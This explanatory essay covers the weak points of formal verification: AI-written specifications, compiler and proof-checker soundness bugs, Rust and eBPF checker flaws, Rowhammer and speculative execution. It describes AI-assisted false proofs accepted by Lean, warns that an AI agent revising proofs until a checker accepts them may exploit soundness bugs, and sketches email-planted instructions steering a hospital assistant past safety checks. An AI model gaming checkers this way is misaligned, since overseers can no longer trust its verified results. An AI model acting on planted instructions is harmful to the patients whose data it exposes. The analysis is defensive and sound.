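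A proper count would also have to define failure and allow for the age of each scheme. KRACK let attackers read real traffic, whereas the lattice attack has had no practical effect so far. The proof for WPA2's handshake was 12 years old when KRACK appeared, and OCB2 lasted about 14 years, so the lack of known failures in a standard published in 2024 is still weak evidence that it is secure.

### When AI writes the specification

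When proofs took years, experts had good reason to study the specification first. Tolmach and Klaus point out that experts spent years on the specification of the seL4 kernel. AI can now write the specification, the proof and often the program, and people may read none of them closely.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, collect several measurements from 2026. When one AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, 89.5% of the statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another test, models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for matching the code. When Claude was asked to describe how the program Etcd implements the Raft protocol, its description passed every check but essentially reproduced the version in the original Raft paper and had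 little to do with Etcd.

Showing an AI model the program can lead it to write a worse specification if the program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave AI models the contest problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. An incorrect program should fail verification against a good specification. But some passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the error or because the model had copied the error into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

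AI can also help find such errors. Amster and colleagues' tool has one model translate a specification back into plain English without access to the original request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation described removing the last, and the second model flagged the difference. Withholding the request from the first model matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification that follows as sorting, even when it describes something else.

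Researchers tested a tool for detecting wrong specifications on textbook programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. All 182 faulty examples passed Dafny's verifier, by design. The tool caught 94.5% of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct ones. If it performed equally well on a company's 1,000 specifications, 50 of them wrong, it would catch about 47 of the wrong ones and raise about 79 false alarms. People would have to read about 126 specifications instead of 1,000, and about three wrong ones would go undetected.

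Those rates may not carry over to large systems, whose requirements are longer and vaguer than those in a textbook exercise. The tool also can't detect mistakes in the English request. If the hospital had written "never open more than one file at a time", the tool would have reported that the specification matched the request, and the assistant could still have opened a million records one by one.

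## Compilers, proof checkers and language guarantees

Suppose the hospital corrects its specification to let the assistant open only one patient's file per task, and proves that the source code obeys it. The hospital's computers run a compiler's translation of that code. If the compiler wrongly removes the check on the number of files as unnecessary, the assistant can open every file in the hospital.

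Compilers, proof checkers and the safety checks built into programming languages all have bugs, and many projects depend on the same few tools. But most of these bugs have no effect unless a program or proof takes a very particular form, so the danger depends heavily on whether someone can deliberately write one that does.

### How a compiler breaks a correct program

A compiler translates a program and also rewrites it to run faster, and many of these rewrites are correct only under certain conditions. Suppose a language stores numbers from 0 to 255, and larger results wrap round to start again from 0. A compiler might shorten *x* × 2 ÷ 2 to *x*, which saves two steps and is right when *x* is 100. But when *x* is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps round to 144, and halving that gives 72. The shortened program returns 200 instead of the 72 that the language requires.

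A miscompilation is an incorrect translation of a program by a compiler. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise definition. For a source program *P* and an input *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the set of results that the language allows, and let *T*(*x*) be the set of results that the translated program can produce. The translation is correct for *x* if everything in *T*(*x*) is also in *P*(*x*). The definition uses sets because languages sometimes allow more than one result. If the source program may print either 3 or 4, a translation that always prints 3 is correct, and one that can print 5 is a miscompilation.

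A miscompilation is worse than a compiler crash because it can stay hidden until the finished program fails in use, whereas the programmer sees a crash at once. Some compiler mistakes do no harm, such as garbling code that a later stage deletes because nothing uses it.

Testers can generate millions of random programs, but they don't know what each one should print. They can instead give the same program to several compilers and compare the results. If three of the translations print 12 and the fourth prints 13, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith generates C programs for this purpose. It has to avoid "undefined behaviour", such as reading past the end of an array, because C then permits any result and the compilers could disagree without any of them being wrong. The method also misses any mistake that all the compilers share.

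Another method, EMI, needs only one compiler. It runs a program on one input, notes which statements the program never reached, and deletes some of them. The shortened program should give the same result on that input, so a different result exposes a miscompilation. Marcozzi and colleagues collected the totals for four families of tools.

| Tools | Method | Bugs reported | Miscompilations among them |
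|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith, to November 2013 | Compares compilers on random programs | 481 | About 120 |
| EMI | Deletes statements that a given input never reaches | More than 1,600 | About 550 |
| Orange3 and Orange4 | Generates calculations with known or matching answers | 60 | About 25 |
| Yarpgen | Generates random programs likely to trigger optimisations | More than 150 | 38 |

That makes about 730 miscompilations, most of them in GCC and LLVM, the two compilers behind much of the world's C software.

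### The compiler with a proof

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. It comes with a machine-checked proof that, if it successfully compiles a program with no undefined behaviour, the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies.

Csmith's developers tested CompCert along with ordinary compilers and published the results in 2011. Lepiller (2019), in *Formal verification of open source software*, quotes their finding that CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six CPU-years of trying. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle end, the stage that does much of the optimising, but CompCert had none there. They found a few bugs in CompCert's unverified parts.

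This is close to the controlled comparison that Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems lacked, because the same tool searched verified and unverified compilers. The comparison isn't perfect, because CompCert does less optimising than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places to go wrong. Still, six CPU-years of testing without finding a wrong translation is some of the best evidence that a proof removes the kind of bug it covers.

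*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the parts of CompCert that its proof does not cover. Several unverified steps turn a program's text into the structured form that the fully verified part works on, and a mistake in those steps can change the program before the proof applies. In one case, a program had two lists with the same name, one with three items and one with four. Under the C standard, a request for the list's size referred to the longer one, but CompCert used the shorter one and set aside three bytes instead of four.

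Other problems came from CompCert's formal definition of C, which is part of its specification. In the version due out when Monniaux and Boulmé wrote, the definition gave an "undefined" result when a program stored a value in part of an uninitialised block of memory and then read it back, although the value was well defined. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no stage in CompCert that would mistranslate a program because of this.

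CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq, and a tool called the extractor converts that code into an ordinary programming language. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program. But they noted that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so few people would have come across its bugs.

Compiling a verified program with a verified compiler doesn't automatically produce verified machine code. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, argues that the verified compiler CompCert would not extend seL4's proof to the compiled code, because the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about what C code means. He considers it safer to compile seL4 with GCC and then prove that that particular output matches the source. Anthropic avoided the question in its October 2026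 work on 123 libraries by proving properties of the compiled code itself.

### How often a miscompilation matters

The tools found these seven hundred miscompilations with artificial programs that nobody would write. Marcozzi and colleagues measured what such bugs do to real software. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing had found 27 of them, users had reported 10, and 8 had turned up during a verification project. They then compiled 309 software packages from Debian, a version of Linux. The packages contained more than 10 million lines of code and included the Apache web server.

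For each bug, the researchers compiled packages with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They checked whether the faulty compiler code ran and went wrong, then compared the two compiled programs. If the programs differed, they ran the package's own tests. For some packages, they also searched by hand for an input that would make the two versions behave differently. The whole study took five months of machine time.

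Almost half of the 27 bugs found by random testing changed the compiled code of at least one package, usually in a tiny fraction of its functions. Those changes caused two test failures, and the 18 bugs found by other means caused one. Across all 45 bugs and 309 packages, that is about one failure for every 4,600 bug-package pairs. The differences that the researchers examined by hand either had no effect or could have one only in very specific circumstances.

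Bugs that users had reported did no more damage than bugs found by random testing, even though the reported bugs had already affected real code. This may be because a bug that breaks one person's program might never arise in anyone else's.

These figures describe accidents, and tests can miss a serious one. If a compiler removed the check behind the hospital's one-file limit, the program would still pass every test that opened only one file. Marcozzi and colleagues also did not study effects on security.

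The rate is also per bug, so the total risk depends on how many bugs remain. If LLVM contained 300 undiscovered miscompilation bugs, each as harmful as the average one in the study, the same packages would have about 20 test failures in total. Undiscovered bugs probably affect real code less often than those already found, so 20 is likely too high.

Newer work has mostly counted bugs without measuring their effects. Lebar (2026), in *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, describes spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, many of them miscompilations. Nobody seems to have tested how these bugs affect a large set of software packages.

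LLVM's developers often check an individual rewrite with Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that the new code does what the old code did. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii tested in 2024 whether Alive2 approves wrong rewrites, which would be dangerous. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and kept the pairs that gave different results when run. They then ran Alive2 on these pairs, where any approval would have been a mistake. They also looked at an optimiser that uses Alive2 to check huge numbers of mostly wrong rewrites. They found very little with either method, though Regehr suspects that bugs remain in features that neither one exercises much.

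### A false disproof in Lean

Proof checkers can also accept invalid proofs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week in its kernel, the small core that does the final check on every proof.

Patrick Hulin found the bug that prompted the first release, on 22 July, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

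The other, more serious bug let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. It had no steps marked as missing.

According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

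The cause was how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a family tree in which each person has a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating a temporary helper type. Some types have a parameter that none of their data uses, and the helper type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could supply something meaningless, derive a contradiction from it, and then prove any statement, because in logic anything follows from a contradiction.

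Lean's front end, which reads what people normally type, does check the parameter. Someone could trigger the bug only by writing a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. An ordinary proof is therefore very unlikely to have depended on the bug by accident, and the Lean (2026) release notes don't mention any established theorem that the fix overturned.

They warn that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected and rates the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. Mathematicians might consider the bug more serious than that, because it could make the checker accept any theorem.

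The bug was a severe test of Lean's advice to run several independent checkers. One checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw because its code for these types is a port of Lean's own. Another, nanoda, checked the parameter correctly, but a week-old copy of it still accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel failed to check contained an expression that the old copy wrongly accepted.

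An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so the second checker was still useful. But nobody could have estimated its value by multiplying failure rates, because a single proof can exploit an unrelated bug in each checker, as Kumar's did. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

### A one-line answer to Fermat

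In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a second false proof, this time of a true statement, Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and Anthropic's Lean version of the proof is 13 million lines long. The false proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* is short enough to fit in a screenshot.

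The bug was in the compiled version of a Lean routine that extracts part of a text, not in Lean's kernel. When a program requested one character at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the text, the compiled routine returned the whole text, although the result should have been empty under Lean's logical definition.

Normally that would affect only programs, but Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, a statement the kernel accepts without proof. Trail of Bits used ordinary reasoning to prove that the piece was empty, and used `native_decide` to "prove" that it wasn't. The kernel applied its rules correctly, but the compiled code had supplied a false axiom.

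The compiler and its routines are thus part of the trusted computing base only for proofs that use this command. A reader can check whether a proof uses it by asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms, where the extra axiom appears by name. By contrast, the overflow that Gopinathan found in Lean's runtime did not cast doubt on any theorem.

The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the flaw about three hours after the report, and a later fix corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

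Lean's record isn't unusually bad. Coq has had about one critical bug a year on average, according to a figure that Monniaux and Boulmé quote. One bug let users prove a contradiction using any type with more than 255 cases. Many verification projects instead rely on solvers, programs that search automatically for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

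### Safety checks in Rust and Linux

Some checkers run automatically on every program and provide a narrower guarantee than a full proof. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any program that could use memory after releasing it, unless the programmer has marked the code as `unsafe`. Linux lets people load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, for instance to monitor network traffic. A verifier checks each one first and should reject any that could read or write memory it isn't allowed to access.

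Bugs in these checkers are hard to find by random testing because a program that wrongly passes the check may not crash. There may also be no second checker to compare results with, whereas Csmith can compare the output of several compilers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) deals with this kind of error, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work.

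Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a trial on 21 old bugs of this kind in four ordinary programs, including the database SQLite. Random testing with AI help found none, and only one when the researchers told the model which rule the program broke. An AI agent that just read the code found 11 without being told the rule and 20 with it. Asking the model to argue in plain language that the code always obeyed the rule, and to investigate each step where the argument failed, found 8 and 21, respectively. So a clean result from random testing is weak evidence that a checker is free of logical errors. However, 21 bugs is a small sample, and the models may have remembered some of them from training.

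Anthropic used attempted proofs to find several dozen ways to break Rust's type safety. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, a five-line program with no `unsafe` code that reads memory it has already freed. The program takes a reference to an item in a list, destroys the item, and then uses the reference. The compiler allows this because it fails to connect the reference with the item's destruction.

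That bug dates from April 2019, when Rust's developers switched on a new way of working out how long a reference stays valid. They received the report on 4 August 2026, and the bug was still open on 3 December. According to Faisal, about 178 similar issues were also open, so Rust's developers have long worked with a list of known exceptions to the guarantee. Anthropic describes its Rust findings as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because on their own they don't give anyone access to a computer.

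Other flaws are in code that the compiler can't fully check. Much of Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, contains `unsafe` code behind functions that programmers may treat as safe. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft laboratory found several memory errors there, some of which a program could trigger without any `unsafe` code of its own. The library relied on things it couldn't guarantee, such as the correct behaviour of user-supplied code or the underlying system. Fonseca and colleagues found the same weakness in the interface code around protocols that had been proved correct.

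The Linux findings were more serious. In *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, the security journalist Antipov (2026) reports that Anthropic found more than a hundred soundness violations in the eBPF verifier. One, present since 2020, let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. The verifier took a correct rule, that a certain kind of memory address is never zero, and applied it to a comparison that looked at only 32 bits of the address. This is like concluding that the last three digits of 5,000 can't all be zeros because 5,000 isn't zero. As a result, the verifier could approve a program that read memory unsafely.

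Many of the hundred violations may be impossible to exploit, and Antipov singles out only this one as allowing somebody to gain privileges. But Linux's developers have treated the verifier's flaws as urgent. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) describes a wave of repairs in early September to several independent flaws, which together could have let programs without special privileges crash the system or gain more control over it.

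### Who chooses the input

The Rust project distinguishes between code that breaks the language's guarantees by accident and code written to break them. In October 2026, jsnell's *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* reported another gap in the compiler's checks. According to Owen's *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (2026), the project gave the bug high priority but said that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Nobody had reported the bug in eleven years, which is consistent with that judgement.

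Coq's developers likewise grade their critical bugs by whether somebody could exploit them by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that such an accident is very unlikely to affect CompCert, because its developers would have to trigger a Coq bug without noticing anything odd in their own code. The bug would also have to let through a wrong optimisation that failed too rarely for testing to catch.

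An error that is very unlikely to occur by accident can be easy to trigger on purpose. Suppose a checker gives the wrong answer for exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit values. A system that processed a million random values every second would trigger the error about once every 585,000 years. An attacker who knows the value needs only one try, and because the checker is deterministic, the same value will work on every machine that runs the same version.

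So the same flaw can be negligible for one user and serious for another. A company whose own staff write all its Rust code can mostly ignore the October bug, but a website that relies only on the compiler's checks to contain strangers' Rust programs cannot. The eBPF verifier is similarly exposed wherever unprivileged users may load programs, since it is supposed to stop the dangerous ones. The rate of one test failure in 4,600 is reassuring because compilers usually translate code from people the user trusts. It would offer little reassurance to a project that accepted code from someone who had studied the compiler's open bug reports.

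Proof checkers used to be safer because mathematicians and engineers had no wish to fool them. An AI agent that keeps revising a proof until the checker accepts it may find a soundness bug without anyone intending it to, because it stops at any proof that passes, valid or not. Anyone who accepts such proofs should use Lean's recommended precautions against dishonest authors, even if everyone involved is honest.

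The hospital can limit its exposure in the same way. If its programmers write the one-file limit, a compiler bug would have to affect that code by chance, and they can test whether the limit works in the finished program. But the hospital might also let the assistant write and run small programs, and rely on a language's safety checks to keep those programs away from other patients' files. An outsider who gets instructions into an email may then be able to choose what code the checker examines, and would need only one known flaw to get past it.

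## Rowhammer, speculative execution and processors that miscalculate

Suppose the hospital's specification correctly limits the assistant to one patient's file per task, the proof is valid, and the compiler translates the program correctly. The limit still depends on the hardware. If the program stores the permitted patient's number as 1,000 and one bit flips in memory, the number may become 1,016, and the program will then limit the assistant to the wrong patient's file.

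Hardware can also leak data that a program isn't allowed to read, or make arithmetic errors. Researchers have often demonstrated attacks that flip bits or extract leaked data, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using one. Companies discovered miscalculating processors because the processors had already damaged real data, with no attacker involved.

### How using one row of memory changes the next

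A computer's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 memory and every 32 in the newer DDR5. To read any data, the chip has to open the whole row that contains it, a step called activation.

Opening a row of memory slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows, which then lose charge a little faster. Normally the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell may lose so much charge that its bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. The next refresh then preserves the wrong value.

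Ordinary programs almost never cause Rowhammer bit flips, because the processor keeps recently used data in its cache and doesn't go back to DRAM each time. Somebody usually has to write a program to cause them, and that program can then change memory it has no permission to touch. If the flipped bit is in the tables that record which memory each program may use, the attacker may gain control of the whole computer.

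In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that hold DRAM chips, and flipped bits in 110 of them (85%). *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary, adds that the oldest affected module dated from 2010 and that all the modules from 2012 and 2013 were affected. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) note that the 2014 tests used special equipment with direct control of the modules, so an attacker limited to software might have succeeded on fewer.

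Manufacturers have since made the cells smaller and packed them closer together, which makes the problem worse. *MOAT* (Qureshi and Qazi, 2024) reports that the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020.

### Ten years of defences

The earliest remedy was to refresh memory more often, which leaves less time for the disturbance to build up between refreshes but slows the computer. Kim and colleagues had already warned that this would either be incomplete or add a large overhead.

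With DDR4, manufacturers began building in target row refresh (TRR), which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that TRR can typically track only 4 to 28 of the thousands of rows in each bank. An attacker who uses enough rows can keep TRR from detecting the ones that matter. In 2020, a tool called TRRespass bypassed TRR on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. In 2022, another tool, Blacksmith, flipped bits on all 40 modules tested.

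DDR5 seemed more resistant at first. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how its version of TRR operates and found far fewer blind spots than in the older one. Their attack, announced in 2025, still flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. On a production computer with default settings, it gave them full control in as little as 109 seconds.

SK Hynix made all 15 devices, but the journalist Arghire reports that nobody should assume other makers' memory is safe. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the test computers by 8.4%. Owners can change the refresh rate in settings, but they can't update the memory chips, as the researchers note in TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes*.

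Manufacturers did not publish how TRR worked, so customers could not check it before buying the memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the effort outsiders needed to find out, which included using specially built test boards. The secrecy delayed both attackers and the discovery that the defence was weak.

Servers have a further layer of protection, error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each block of data so that the computer can detect and repair small errors. Engineers designed it for accidental errors, which usually change one bit at a time. Google judges that current ECC can't reliably detect errors an attacker causes. In *ECC.fail* (2025), Kamadan, Wang and colleagues flipped bits on DDR4 servers with all error correction switched on.

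### Graphics memory, from eight flips to thousands

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, and for ten years nobody had flipped a bit in it by hammering. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes tests on three NVIDIA products, with 30 hours of hammering for each memory bank. The RTX A6000, a workstation card, had eight flips across four banks. There were none in the A100, a data-centre processor with a different kind of memory, or in a laptop's RTX 3080.

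The few flips on the A6000 were enough to reduce the accuracy of a machine-learning model stored in its memory. NVIDIA advised its customers to switch on ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. This was sensible advice at the time, as a short calculation shows.

The ECC on these cards probably works on blocks of 16 bytes. The card can correct one wrong bit in a block, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three wrong bits can look like a different single error, so the card "corrects" the wrong bit and passes on bad data. An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same block to cause an error the card can't correct. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks, and the 2025 tests produced about 16 flips per gigabyte. If those flips fell at random, the chance of any two sharing a block would be about one in 560,000.

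A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card, the A6000, about 7,000 times the earlier number. At that rate, chance alone would put two flips in the same block nearly 100 times per gigabyte. Across the four workstation cards tested (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), the rate ranged from about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte. The highest published figure for DDR4 is about 550,000.

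Across four banks on each card, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips. Random placement would have produced about 265, so the attackers apparently only needed to cause enough flips, without aiming at particular blocks.

With ECC turned on, the A6000 averaged one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until somebody reset it. Lin and colleagues also used the errors to take control of the computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this works on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested it only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on.

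NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026) notes in a summary for research computing centres that Rowhammer is a general problem with DRAM rather than with NVIDIA's products, and that the attack has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. An organisation that counts flaws by CVE entries would therefore miss it.

This history makes it hard to interpret the 2025 tests that found no bit flips on the A100 and the RTX 3080. Researchers found thousands of times more flips on the A6000 within a year because their testing improved, not because its memory got worse. Lin and colleagues did not test the A100 or the 3080, so their work doesn't show whether the stronger method would flip bits there. Two laboratory studies have found disturbance in HBM2, an earlier version of the A100's memory, so that type of memory isn't immune in principle.

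### What a proof about activation counts covers

The most promising defence replaces TRR's short list with a counter for every row. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, has added this to DDR5 as an option called per-row activation counting (PRAC), along with a signal for requesting a pause from the processor while the chip refreshes rows at risk. Google, which helped define PRAC, says upcoming memory will support it but current DDR5 systems don't.

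Counting activations doesn't by itself make a chip safe. PRAC grew out of an earlier Microsoft design called Panopticon. Qureshi and Qazi found that when Panopticon was set to act after 128 activations, an attacker could still make one row reach 1,152, because rows waited in a queue. They proposed a replacement, MOAT, which they describe as provably secure. MOAT signals for a pause when a row reaches 64 activations. The standard allows a few more activations before the pause takes effect and between pauses, so the count can exceed 64, but their analysis shows that it never exceeds 99.

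The reasoning that leads from this result to safe memory has two steps:

- No row receives more than 99 activations before the chip refreshes its neighbours.
- No cell loses its data if the rows near it receive 99 activations or fewer.

The proof covers only the first step. Qureshi and Qazi define a successful attack as one that pushes a row over the activation limit, whether or not a bit flips. The second step is a claim about physics, and the evidence for it comes from measuring chips.

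For ordinary Rowhammer, MOAT's limit of 99 activations looks well within the safe range. The most sensitive chips of 2020 needed about 4,800 activations to flip a bit, nearly 50 times that limit. But Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues tested 164 chips for *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) and found that the number of activations a row can withstand changes unpredictably over time. In the worst case, a row's highest value was 3.5 times its lowest. If a row that measured 4,800 could vary that much, it might sometimes flip at about 1,400, which is still well above 99.

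The variation is a bigger problem when the limit is set close to what the chips can stand, which will be more tempting as cells shrink. One row showed its lowest value only after 94,467 measurements. Testing every row in a single bank that many times would take about 29 days, and the next measurement could still be lower. Olgun and colleagues suggest using a safety margin and adding ECC. For one defence, a 10% margin slowed the computer by 5.9% and a 50% margin by 45%. They don't guarantee that even a large margin would prevent every flip.

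MOAT's count does not cover other ways of disturbing memory. In RowPress, a program keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly, and needs far fewer activations to do damage. Qureshi and Qazi explicitly exclude RowPress and say chip designers can deal with it by changing the circuits.

MOAT and similar defences refresh only the few rows nearest the one being opened. Their designers couldn't have excluded ColumnDisturb, because nobody had reported it yet. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) showed in *ColumnDisturb* that opening a row also disturbs cells that share its vertical wires, in as many as 3,072 rows. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) lists ColumnDisturb beside Rowhammer and RowPress as a third known way in which reading DRAM can corrupt it.

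ColumnDisturb is slow to flip bits and so far poses little threat. Chips from all three major manufacturers showed it, but bits flipped within the normal 64-millisecond refresh period in only one module, at 63.6 milliseconds. Yüksel and colleagues expect it to get worse as cells shrink. Refreshing all memory often enough to prevent it could cut a future system's throughput by 42%, so they propose refreshing only the vulnerable rows that often.

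MOAT's bound is still valuable. TRR had no published limit, so the only way to learn its weaknesses was to break it. A manufacturer that uses MOAT can state exactly the most activations a row can receive, and physicists can then look for ways to flip a bit with fewer.

### Volunteers' computers and real attackers

Most Rowhammer studies test fewer than five memory modules, on laboratory machines. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues gave out thousands of USB sticks with automatic testing software. Between December 2024 and June 2025 they received results from 822 computers and found bit flips on 93 (11%).

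| Study | Hardware | Share with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | Modules in special test equipment | 110 of 129 (85%) |
| TRRespass, 2020 | DDR4 modules | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Blacksmith, 2022 | DDR4 modules | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Phoenix, announced 2025 | DDR5 devices from one maker | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Heckel and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Volunteers' computers | 93 of 822 (11%) |

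The gap between 11% and 100% is partly a difference between automatic software and experts who adjust an attack to the machine in front of them. About half of the volunteers' results without flips came from computers on which the software never worked out how the memory was laid out. Longer tests also found more: 5% of three-hour runs produced flips, compared with 11% of eight-hour runs and 31% of 60-hour runs. (The 60-hour figure includes computers at the researchers' own institution, so it may reflect different hardware as well as more time.)

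Heckel and colleagues found no flips in any of the 83 sets of results from DDR5 computers, but their test did not include the only tool then known to work on DDR5. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the memory is safe. With a suitable test, it would have put the share of DDR5 computers that are vulnerable below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The Phoenix attack flipped bits on every DDR5 device it was tried on.

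The 11% figure may be more useful for estimating the risk from an ordinary criminal, since criminals prefer attacks that don't need an expert. The laboratory results better reflect the risk from a skilled attacker with one valuable target and plenty of time.

According to *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025), no Rowhammer attack is known outside academic research. The review covers 32 papers containing 48 experiments and identifies six recurring weaknesses, including small samples, unrealistic scenarios and attackers with more abilities than real ones would have. An attacker must also already be able to run a program on the target computer, and by then often has an easier way to continue, such as an unpatched bug or a stolen password.

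Some Rowhammer attacks could have gone unnoticed. A flipped bit looks the same whether an attacker, a cosmic ray or a worn-out module caused it, and a technician who sees a server crash will probably restart it or replace the memory. Still, criminals who use a technique thousands of times tend to get caught. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that Rowhammer isn't a common criminal tool, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has ever used it.

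### Why a processor works ahead

Rowhammer changes data. Speculative execution can reveal it, even when every part of the processor works as its designers intended.

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. Suppose the hospital's program checks whether a requested file belongs to the permitted patient, and has to fetch that patient's number from main memory. While fetching the number, the processor predicts the outcome of the check from earlier results and carries on as if the prediction were right. If the check has passed a thousand times in a row, the processor will start opening the next file before the current check is finished.

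When the number arrives and the check fails, the processor discards the results of the work it did in advance, so the program never receives the forbidden file. But some of the data may still be in the cache, the small, fast memory where the processor keeps recent data. A program can tell which data is in the cache by measuring how long it takes to load, and may be able to work out a secret from that.

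A processor's programming manual defines what each instruction must compute, but usually not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache. A proof that relies on the manual can therefore remain valid while secrets leak through timing or the cache, which is why seL4's developers acknowledge that their hardware model omits some ways information can leak.

In January 2018, several groups of researchers disclosed two families of attack. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues) showed how wrong predictions could make a program leak its own secrets. It found the weakness in processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, which were in billions of devices. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues) described a more specific flaw. When a program tried to read memory it was not allowed to read, some processors used the data before refusing the request, so an ordinary program could read the operating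 system's memory. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades and some from Arm and IBM, but not AMD's.

Processors had used speculative execution since the 1990s, so the flaw behind Spectre had been latent in almost every computer for about 20 years. It was also a common-cause failure on an unusual scale, since a company that kept its secrets on three different brands of computer could have found all three vulnerable.

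### The repairs since 2018

Designers could remove Meltdown from new processors by making them check permission earlier. Spectre is harder to remove because it comes from prediction itself, and a processor that never predicted would be very slow. Researchers have kept finding variants, several of which got past earlier fixes.

| Year | Name | Processors | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel | Data in areas protected even from the operating system |
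| 2019 | RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad | Intel | Data passing through internal buffers |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Older AMD and Intel | Operating-system memory, despite a common software fix for Spectre |
| 2023 | Downfall | Intel, 6th to 11th generation | Data that other programs had recently used |
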